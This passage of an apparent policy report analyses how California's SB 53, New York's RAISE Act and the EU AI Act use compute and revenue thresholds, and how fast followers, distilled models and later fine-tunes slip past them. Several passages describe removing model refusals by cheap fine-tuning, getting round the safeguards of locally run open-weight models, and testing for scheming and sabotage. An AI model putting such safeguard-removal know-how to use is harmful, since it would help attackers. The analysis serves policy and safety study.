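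New York's exemption for academic research at its accredited colleges and universities therefore currently makes no practical difference. Even if it did, it would not cover a company that professors set up to sell a model, or an independent institute such as Ai2, which is not a university.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer makes no exception for universities, and under the revenue test they could face stricter rules than a rich start-up. A large private university with a hospital can take in well over $500 million a year in tuition and patient fees. If it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would probably be a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework, while SSI, with $8 billion from investors, would not. The governor's Working Group had this problem in mind when it warned against judging developers by their size.

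A non-profit institute that lives on donations would be harder to classify, because gifts and grants may not count as revenue.

Research institutions are closer to reaching the threshold in the EU, where it is ten times lower. If the developers of Apertus trained a successor of the same size on 24 trillion tokens, they would reach 10^25 operations, and the publicly funded model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. The training run would cost about $18 million at commercial prices, which a national research programme could afford.

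Two exclusions in the EU AI Act might help the developers of Apertus. The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The second exclusion ends when the model is released on the market, and the first is difficult to claim for a model like Apertus, whose licence lets anyone download it and use it in a business. A university that shares a model only with other researchers has a better case for the first exclusion than one that publishes the weights, even if both regard their work as research.

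It is also debatable whether a university that gives a model away is acting "in the course of a commercial activity", as the definition of placing on the market requires. The European Commission could settle the matter for a particular model by accepting a rebuttal, since a public model trained with 10^25 operations will usually be far behind the most advanced ones. For the same reason, the Commission is unlikely to designate a model below that threshold.

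### How close the new companies are to the leading models

Thinking Machines describes Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The scores in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) bear this out. They compare it with two leading models of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and with several Chinese models, including GLM 5.2:

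| Test | Inkling | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 29.7% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.3% | 62.1% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2, rating) | 1238 | 1514 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 97.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
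| Following instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

The difference is largest on long practical tasks. The rating for professional work comes from comparing two models' answers to the same task. On the usual scale for such ratings, Claude Fable 5's 522-point lead over Inkling means it would win about 95% of their comparisons. The four models score almost the same on the mathematics test, but only because they are all close to a perfect score.

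Inkling does better in some narrower areas. On IFBench, it follows instructions more reliably than either leading model. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, it scored 1257, against 1329 for Claude Fable 5 and 1260 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these scores use the standard Elo scale, people would prefer Claude Fable 5's work to Inkling's only about 60% of the time.

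Reflection's Beam may be closer to the frontier. It is meant to rival GLM 5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*), and Deutscher writes that it approaches models four times its size on some benchmarks. If Beam matched GLM 5.2 on every test, it would be only 2.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol in programming but well behind both leading models on expert questions and professional work. However, Beam may not match GLM 5.2, and the leading developers have improved their models since July.

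Scores like these measure how far a model is from the best one, not how dangerous it is. Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities, although no state law required it to. It examined the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, partly using versions with refusals suppressed, to see what the model could do without safeguards. It also tested for deception and sabotage, and found the model "materially below frontier capabilities" in that area.

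The model card gives no scores for the weapons and cyberattack tests. It concludes that Inkling presents no risk of "material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem", which compares Inkling with other freely available models rather than with a fixed level of danger. If every developer used this comparison, each could release a model slightly more capable than the last and find little added risk, and together they could pass a level of danger that none of them would have accepted in one step. A safety framework with capability thresholds set in advance could prevent this. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, also found the card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American laboratories.

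Forecasts of when these companies will catch up vary too much to be useful to legislators. FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks among the top five on a recognised index or, for a company that releases nothing, if outside experts credibly judge it to be that good. One of its forecasts puts SSI there in April 2031, Reflection in October 2031 and Thinking Machines in January 2032. Elsewhere it gives June 2030 for SSI and June 2034 for Reflection. The uncertainty is greatest for SSI, which has released no model to test.

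## Fast followers and models built on other developers' models

A fast follower is a developer that matches the capability of the leading models some months later, often at much lower cost. Many of the best-known followers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM). They mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones. Researchers therefore estimate the followers' lag by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

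### How many months behind

Researchers measure the lag by scoring all the models on one scale and finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. If an open-weight model released in June matches a score that a closed model first reached the previous December, it is six months behind.

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure the lag and found an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

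The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, gets a longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A computer finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's published scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

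Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and GPT-5.5 at 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern, with a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Private tests are the better guide because developers can train for public tests, and public questions can leak into training data by accident.

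Hacking ability matters more for catastrophic risk than an overall capability score does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI (2026) separately found that the model matched the overall capability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

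| Source | Follower | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
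| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to overturn these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, and that this lead might have collapsed. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that an improved version had overtaken even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

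Hacking tests of the original K3 showed a much wider gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models wrote attacks that could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. A follower can match the leaders on a general index and still be well behind on a dangerous skill, so no single number of months describes the lag.

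### The followers' compute and revenue

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of one recent model from each of the four Chinese companies:

| Developer | Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Not published |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7, December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No | About $43 million in 2024 |
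| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Annual rate above $1 billion by August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | No | More than $100 billion a year |

None of these models is a frontier model under the state laws. Alibaba's revenue is over 200 times the $500 million threshold, but on these figures the company has no duties because its model is too small.

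Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 are about equally capable, but only Grok 4 is above the American compute threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, and the margins of error overlap.

The followers' newest models are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), but how many it uses for each token matters more. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters, about 90 billion are active, and the thresholds correspond to these amounts of training text:

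- 10^25 ÷ (6 × 90 × 10^9) ≈ 18.5 trillion tokens
- 10^26 ÷ (6 × 90 × 10^9) ≈ 185 trillion tokens

K3 would have needed only a fifth more training text than K2 to pass the European threshold, but twelve times as much as K2 to pass the American one. According to Huxiu, the later K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning and no new pre-training. SB 53 counts that extra compute toward K3's total, but even if it doubled a total of 2 × 10^25, the new total would be well below 10^26.

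But Moonshot may soon meet the revenue test. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Huxiu. If sales stay at the August rate, Moonshot will earn about $417 million in the last five months of 2026, on top of at least $50 million in June and July. It would then need only $33 million from the first five months to reach $500 million for the year. From 1 January 2027, the compute test may be the only reason Moonshot doesn't count as a large frontier developer.

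DeepSeek's position is harder to judge. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count towards the $500 million.

### Whether the state laws reach a foreign developer

If a Chinese company did cross both thresholds, its location would not clearly exempt it from SB 53. The bill text archived by AGORA defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, with no requirement about location. Deploying a model includes making it available to a third party for copying, so a free download counts, and the text doesn't specify where the third party has to be.

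A foreign company could still argue that a state's law doesn't apply to it. American courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within the state unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. They also need jurisdiction over the company, which usually depends on its dealings with the state, such as selling subscriptions to Californians. The case for jurisdiction is weaker if the developer has only posted its weights on an international website. Moonshot posted the weights of K3.1 Pro on such a site in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But Moonshot also sells access to its models and earns more abroad than in China, though it isn't clear how much comes from California.

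New York's act is formally broader because it covers a foreign frontier model that another company runs in the state. But the foreign developer would still have to publish the framework, because the company running the model didn't train it. A developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a fine, unless its American customers or hosting companies insisted that it comply.

For now, exemption by geography alone is mostly hypothetical. None of the four Chinese companies is known to depend on it, and they appear to be outside the state laws because of the compute threshold. Geography matters more in the EU, because Qwen3-Max and Kimi K3 are probably above the threshold there, but a developer that lets anyone download its weights can hardly claim to have stayed out of the European market. Mistral, the leading French follower, could stay out only by giving up its home market.

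The federal government doesn't fill the gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly covers only closed models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### How distillation works

Followers can save compute by inventing more efficient methods, but also by learning from a leading model directly. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher:

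1. The developer writes or collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example programs that fail when it runs them.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

For each token, training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose. If *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.1. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

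The method takes little compute because the student model needs only the solutions that the teacher model has already found. In reinforcement learning, a model may try a hard problem hundreds of times before it finds a good solution.

Suppose a company has trained a student with 30 billion active parameters, using 3 × 10^24 operations. It then buys 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens in all, from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train:

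| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Given | 2 × 10^26 |
| Training the student before distillation | Given | 3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the answers | 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) | 2 × 10^22 |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) | 9 × 10^21 |

Distillation adds 0.3% to the student model's training compute, or about 1% including the compute used to generate the teacher model's answers. Training the teacher took 67 times as much compute as training the student, and none of it is included in the student's total.

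The student model learns mainly the skills that the prompts cover, and it needs enough training of its own to make use of the teacher's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results in hacking. If K3 learned from American models that refuse most hacking requests, it would have had few answers to copy. But K3's strength doesn't have to come from distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a commentary by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods on "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI have.

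### How the laws count a distilled model

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. It counts the compute used for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student isn't a changed version of its teacher, so the natural reading leaves out the teacher's training. The student in the example would then have a total of about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. The law's list of what to count may not be complete, so a regulator could try to add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but that would barely change the total.

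The first version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distillation. A student model counted as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if the student used far fewer than 10^26 operations. At $2.60 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's top speed, $5 million pays for about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so the student in the example would have narrowly qualified.

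The clause would still have missed many followers, because the act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A start-up with a single $6 million student was far below that threshold. The clause mainly affected rich companies that distil their own large models into smaller ones, and followers that had spent heavily on a series of students. Applying it also required proof that the teacher was a frontier model, which is hard to get if the teacher's developer keeps its training compute secret.

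The clause disappeared when New York adopted California's definitions, so no state law now has a rule on distillation.

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers but not the compute used to train the teacher. This raises the student's total from 3.01 × 10^24 to 3.03 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. Designation addresses distillation better than any way of counting compute, because the regulator can assess what the student can do without having to prove where it learned it.

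### When a second developer modifies a model

With open weights, another company can continue the training. Suppose developer A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated developer B trains it with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

If A had done all of this, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier *model* adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, without saying that the same developer must have done both, so the finished model probably qualifies. But a frontier *developer* is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. A used 9 × 10^25 and B used 2 × 10^25, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. Because SB 53's duties fall on frontier developers, neither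 would then have to publish anything about the model, even though it is above the threshold.

A regulator could argue that B has to count A's run because the specification includes "the original training run". This would close the gap, but a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would also become a frontier developer. The legislature probably didn't intend that, and the words "the person has used" seem designed to prevent it.

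The gap may also exist within a single corporate group. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own but has no such rule for compute. If one subsidiary did the original training and another did the reinforcement learning, each could claim to be below 10^26 operations. A court might reject such an obvious arrangement, but doing so would not be easy under the law's text.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For A's model, which used 9 × 10^25, that threshold is 3 × 10^25. B used 2 × 10^25, so it doesn't become a provider. A still has the systemic-risk duties for its original model if that model is on the EU market. If B had used 4 × 10^25, it would have become the provider of the modified model, with systemic-risk duties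 of its own.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is another general-purpose model.

The European rule can also miss a model whose total training compute exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and the modification 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. But neither company is presumed to provide a systemic-risk model, because the original was below the threshold and the modification used less than a third of the original's compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the modifier a provider.

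Compute is an especially poor measure of modifications that remove safeguards. Training a model with 90 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of compliant answers to dangerous requests would take about 5.4 × 10^19 operations. That could be enough to stop the model from refusing such requests, but it is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute originally used to train any model above the European threshold. The person who did this would have no duties as a provider in the EU or as a frontier developer in California.

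### Whether followers are safer because leaders go first

Supporters of a high threshold can argue that followers add little risk. By the time a follower's model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a leading developer has had a model at that level for months. The leader has tested for the danger and published its findings, and defenders have had time to respond. If the leader's model caused no catastrophe, a later model with the same capability probably won't either.

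This is partly right, because six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, and governments can learn from the leaders' results what to expect from followers. But progress has sped up, so defenders now have more new dangers to prepare for in the same few months.

A leading developer's safety record isn't evidence that a follower's model is safe. The leader's model may have caused no catastrophe because the company trained it to refuse dangerous requests, checked its answers with separate filters and closed the accounts of people who misused it. Matching the model's ability doesn't give a follower these protections, so it has to build its own.

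Government tests suggest that some followers have built much weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and helped to develop cyberattacks. It was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs it on their own computers can get around the safeguards altogether. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

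The same tests show why a weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from K3, which attempts the tasks it is given, than from a stronger model that refuses. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of danger to small, badly protected organisations than to large ones.

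A few months' delay doesn't always give defenders enough time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because the same model can help a company with skilled engineers and endanger a hospital that has none.

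SB 53 gives little support to the idea that a danger matters less once another model has introduced it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if that information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". A covered developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's model already gives out the same weapon instructions, though a follower below the compute threshold doesn't have to consider the risk.

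## Whether exemption explains the absence of a framework

Many developers exempt from the safety framework laws have published no framework, but exemption may not be the reason for this non-adoption. An exempt developer can publish a framework voluntarily, and a developer covered by the laws can fail to publish one.

### Four kinds of developer

SB 53 is the only law in force that makes developers publish a framework, so the table uses it to decide who is exempt.

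| | Has published a framework | Has published none |
|---|---|---|
| Must publish under SB 53 | xAI | No known case (Alibaba comes closest, under EU law) |
| Need not publish under SB 53 | Magic | Thinking Machines Lab |

xAI almost certainly has to publish, given the estimated size of Grok 4 and the revenue of its parent company SpaceX. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with SB 53.

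Magic, an American start-up that builds AI programmers, published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before the law required any developer to do so. The company isn't known to have come near either of California's thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes the policy in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of published frameworks.

Thinking Machines is exempt because its Inkling model is too small, and it has no framework. It fits the simple pattern that exempt companies don't publish frameworks. So do Reflection AI, DeepSeek and, from the little that outsiders know about it, SSI.

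No developer is known to be violating SB 53 by failing to publish a framework, though a company that keeps its training compute secret could be doing so unnoticed. The closest case is Alibaba under EU law, since its Qwen3-Max model is probably above the EU threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Alibaba had no published framework, but the company may still be complying because EU law doesn't require providers to make a framework public.

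Not adopting a framework can be mistaken for breaking the law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, labels Mistral's thin documentation for its Mixtral model as a violation of SB 53. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in late 2023, almost two years before Newsom signed the act. The passage the dataset cites is also a legislative finding, which imposes no duty on anyone.

A published framework doesn't show that a company is careful, either. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave xAI a D for its safety framework, and gave Alibaba and Zhipu, which have no published framework, a D-.

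### The argument from costs

The claim that exemption causes non-adoption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exempt developers have no duty to publish a framework.
2. Without a duty, publishing costs a developer more than it returns.
3. So exempt developers do not publish.

The state laws do not require exempt developers to publish a framework, but some of these developers have duties elsewhere or have made voluntary commitments. Thinking Machines probably has the full safety duties in the EU. Mistral and Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. All the signatories promised to publish a framework, though there is no penalty for failing to do so.

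The premise about costs is harder to defend. Writing the document costs little. METR's free template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers not yet at the frontier and begins with low-cost tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that even a company bound by SB 53 could write very little, because nothing in the act stops a large company from admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

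Keeping to a framework is harder than writing one. An exempt developer has an advantage here, because it doesn't break SB 53 by ignoring its own framework, although general laws against misleading customers might apply. The remaining risk is embarrassment over an abandoned pledge, which a developer avoids if it never makes one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and its reviewers criticised them for it.

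Thinking Machines is a useful test, because it paid for the expensive part and left out the cheap one. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks.
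- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

After this and the company's own tests, a framework would have cost Thinking Machines little more, so the cost of testing doesn't explain why it hasn't published one. The company says it plans to publish a framework that covers evaluations, access and "stop conditions" as it learns from its models. It may not have decided yet when it would stop, and a company that publishes such conditions early gives up some freedom over later releases.

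Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a safety framework. Let *B* be what it expects to gain from publishing, such as customers' trust or influence over future laws. Let *C* be the cost of publishing, and *P* what the company expects to lose if it breaks a duty to publish.

- Without a duty, the company publishes if *B* > *C*.
- With a duty, it publishes if *B* + *P* > *C*.

Exemption explains why a company has no framework only when *B* < *C* < *B* + *P*, where *B* is the benefit to the company of publishing one, *C* is the cost, and *P* is the expected penalty for not publishing. Suppose the cost is $3 million and the expected penalty is $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation. A company that values the benefits at $2.5 million will publish only if it has to. One that values them at $4 million will publish anyway, and one that values them at $1 million would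 rather pay the fine. In practice the range is wider, since breaking the law can bring repeated fines and bad publicity. The range may be close to zero for a foreign developer that can ignore a fine.

### Exempt developers that published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, before any law required one. Developers therefore sometimes publish frameworks without a legal duty.

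Most of the twelve are large companies that could expect regulation sooner or later, so the smaller and regional signatories of the Seoul commitments make a better test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts 20 signatories in all. Leaving out the leading American developers and the big technology companies, ten remain, and none of them is known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. By December 2025, according to METR, they had divided as follows:

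| Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|
| Magic (US) | Inflection AI (US) |
| Cohere (Canada) | Mistral (France) |
| Naver (South Korea) | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) |
| G42 (UAE) | Zhipu (China) |
| | 01.AI (China) |
| | MiniMax (China) |

All ten developers made the same promise and appear to have the same legal status in California, so exemption can't explain why four published a framework and six didn't. Exemption might still help explain why so few did, since all five leading American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have one.

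Two more signatories partly met their commitments. IBM summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Exemption may have more effect on whether companies update their frameworks than on whether they publish them. METR's list gave revision dates for only four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI), none of which is among the four exempt publishers in the table. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but a company that publishes voluntarily can leave its framework untouched for years.

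### Publication dates and legal dates

If legal duties cause companies to publish, new frameworks should appear around the dates the duties began. The table also includes February 2025, the month of the Paris summit for which the signatories had promised to have their frameworks ready.

| Date | What happened | First frameworks | New versions and compliance documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Voluntary deadline | At least seven, January to March | Google DeepMind (February) |
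| 2 August 2025 | EU duties began | None known | Google DeepMind (September) |
| 1 January 2026 | California's duties began | None known | Anthropic and xAI (December), Microsoft and Anthropic (February) |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement began | None known | Google DeepMind (April), OpenAI (May), xAI (June), Meta (by June) |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's duties begin | Too early | Too early |

The figure of seven combines two counts. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least twelve companies had frameworks and that more than half of them had announced theirs that year. METR had already counted twelve by late March. If both counted the same companies, at least seven frameworks appeared in the first three months of 2025. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is consistent with this, as it dates Naver's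 framework to 2024 and those of Amazon and G42 to 2025.

More first frameworks therefore followed the voluntary deadline than all the legal dates combined. Some companies may have been preparing for the EU's rules, which had already been enacted. But Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says it began with the Seoul commitments. The number of companies with frameworks also didn't change between March and December 2025, although the EU's duties started during that period.

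The legal dates more clearly affected companies that already had a framework. Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the act took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to do so. xAI followed two days before the act took effect.

The best evidence that regulation shapes these frameworks comes from Microsoft, which gives reasons for its revisions in a change log. The company revised its framework in February 2026, after the EU finished its Code and California and New York passed their acts. It added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it tracks, and changed how often it updates the document "to align with regulatory obligations". The additions are thin. Microsoft defines four levels of danger for weapons, cyberattacks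 and autonomy, but for the two new risks it says only that it is still studying methods.

OpenAI (2026) published a compliance document on 28 May 2026, citing both SB 53 and the EU Code. That was almost five months after California's duties began but only nine weeks before the European Commission could start to impose fines. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework and may have relied on it until then. xAI (2026) put its framework into effect on 30 June, a month before EU enforcement. The framework takes its terms from the Code and cites the Code as the basis for its choice of four main risks.

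Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its earlier Frontier AI Framework and added loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta also promises to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, much as SB 53 requires. Google DeepMind's April update does not explicitly cite legal requirements as a reason for its changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says the framework's clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google is meeting some of its regulatory obligations.

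A company that must meet a legal minimum can still strengthen or weaken promises that go beyond it. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document alongside an older voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which weakened its commitment on pausing development. The Future of Life Institute has asked the company to reverse that change.

### What else could explain the pattern

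The comparison covers few companies and does not settle the question. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the five American developers had frameworks both before and after the duties began, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had none at either time. Stronger evidence would come from an exempt developer without a framework that grew past California's thresholds and then either published one or didn't, but no such case is known.

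Existing frameworks may also have shaped the law, because they were already common among major developers when California legislated. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Legislators drew the thresholds around companies that had mostly published frameworks already, so covered companies would have had more frameworks than exempt ones even if the law had not changed anyone's behaviour.

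Companies also had good reasons besides a legal deadline to revise their frameworks in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The US government then agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued four versions of its voluntary policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and another four between February and May 2026, which was more than SB 53 required. In explaining its compliance document, Anthropic also said that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years.

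Several other things could explain why exempt companies don't publish:

- **Staff.** A small company may have nobody to write a framework. But Magic is small and has one, while Alibaba is enormous and doesn't.
- **Government pressure.** Every company on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments, and none of SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did. A public promise to governments seems to have worked for more than half of those that made it. However, companies that already meant to publish were probably more willing to sign. In China, pressure may work differently, since the Future of Life Institute says that Zhipu and Alibaba leave the most serious risks to government guidance.
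- **Open release.** Nearly all the companies without a framework release model weights, which they can't recall if a model proves dangerous. That makes it harder to promise effective safeguards, but Meta and Nvidia both published frameworks while releasing open-weight models. It isn't a legal excuse either. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the act, notes that large developers have the same duties whether or not they release their weights.
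- **Beliefs about risk.** The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier models. A company that doesn't believe in a risk has little reason to write about how it will manage it.

Mistral's beliefs are probably the best explanation for its lack of a framework, as it signed the Seoul commitments and is based in the EU, where the law is strictest. A legal duty would be much more likely to produce a framework at Thinking Machines, which takes the risks seriously and has already done the tests, than at Mistral.

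### Training kept just below a threshold

A threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could drop below California's compute threshold by cutting less than 5% of the compute, which would save money and hardly weaken the model. A company planning 3 × 10^26 operations would have to cut two-thirds. Staying below the threshold therefore makes sense only for runs that would otherwise end slightly above it. A company that the revenue test already exempts would also gain little by doing so.

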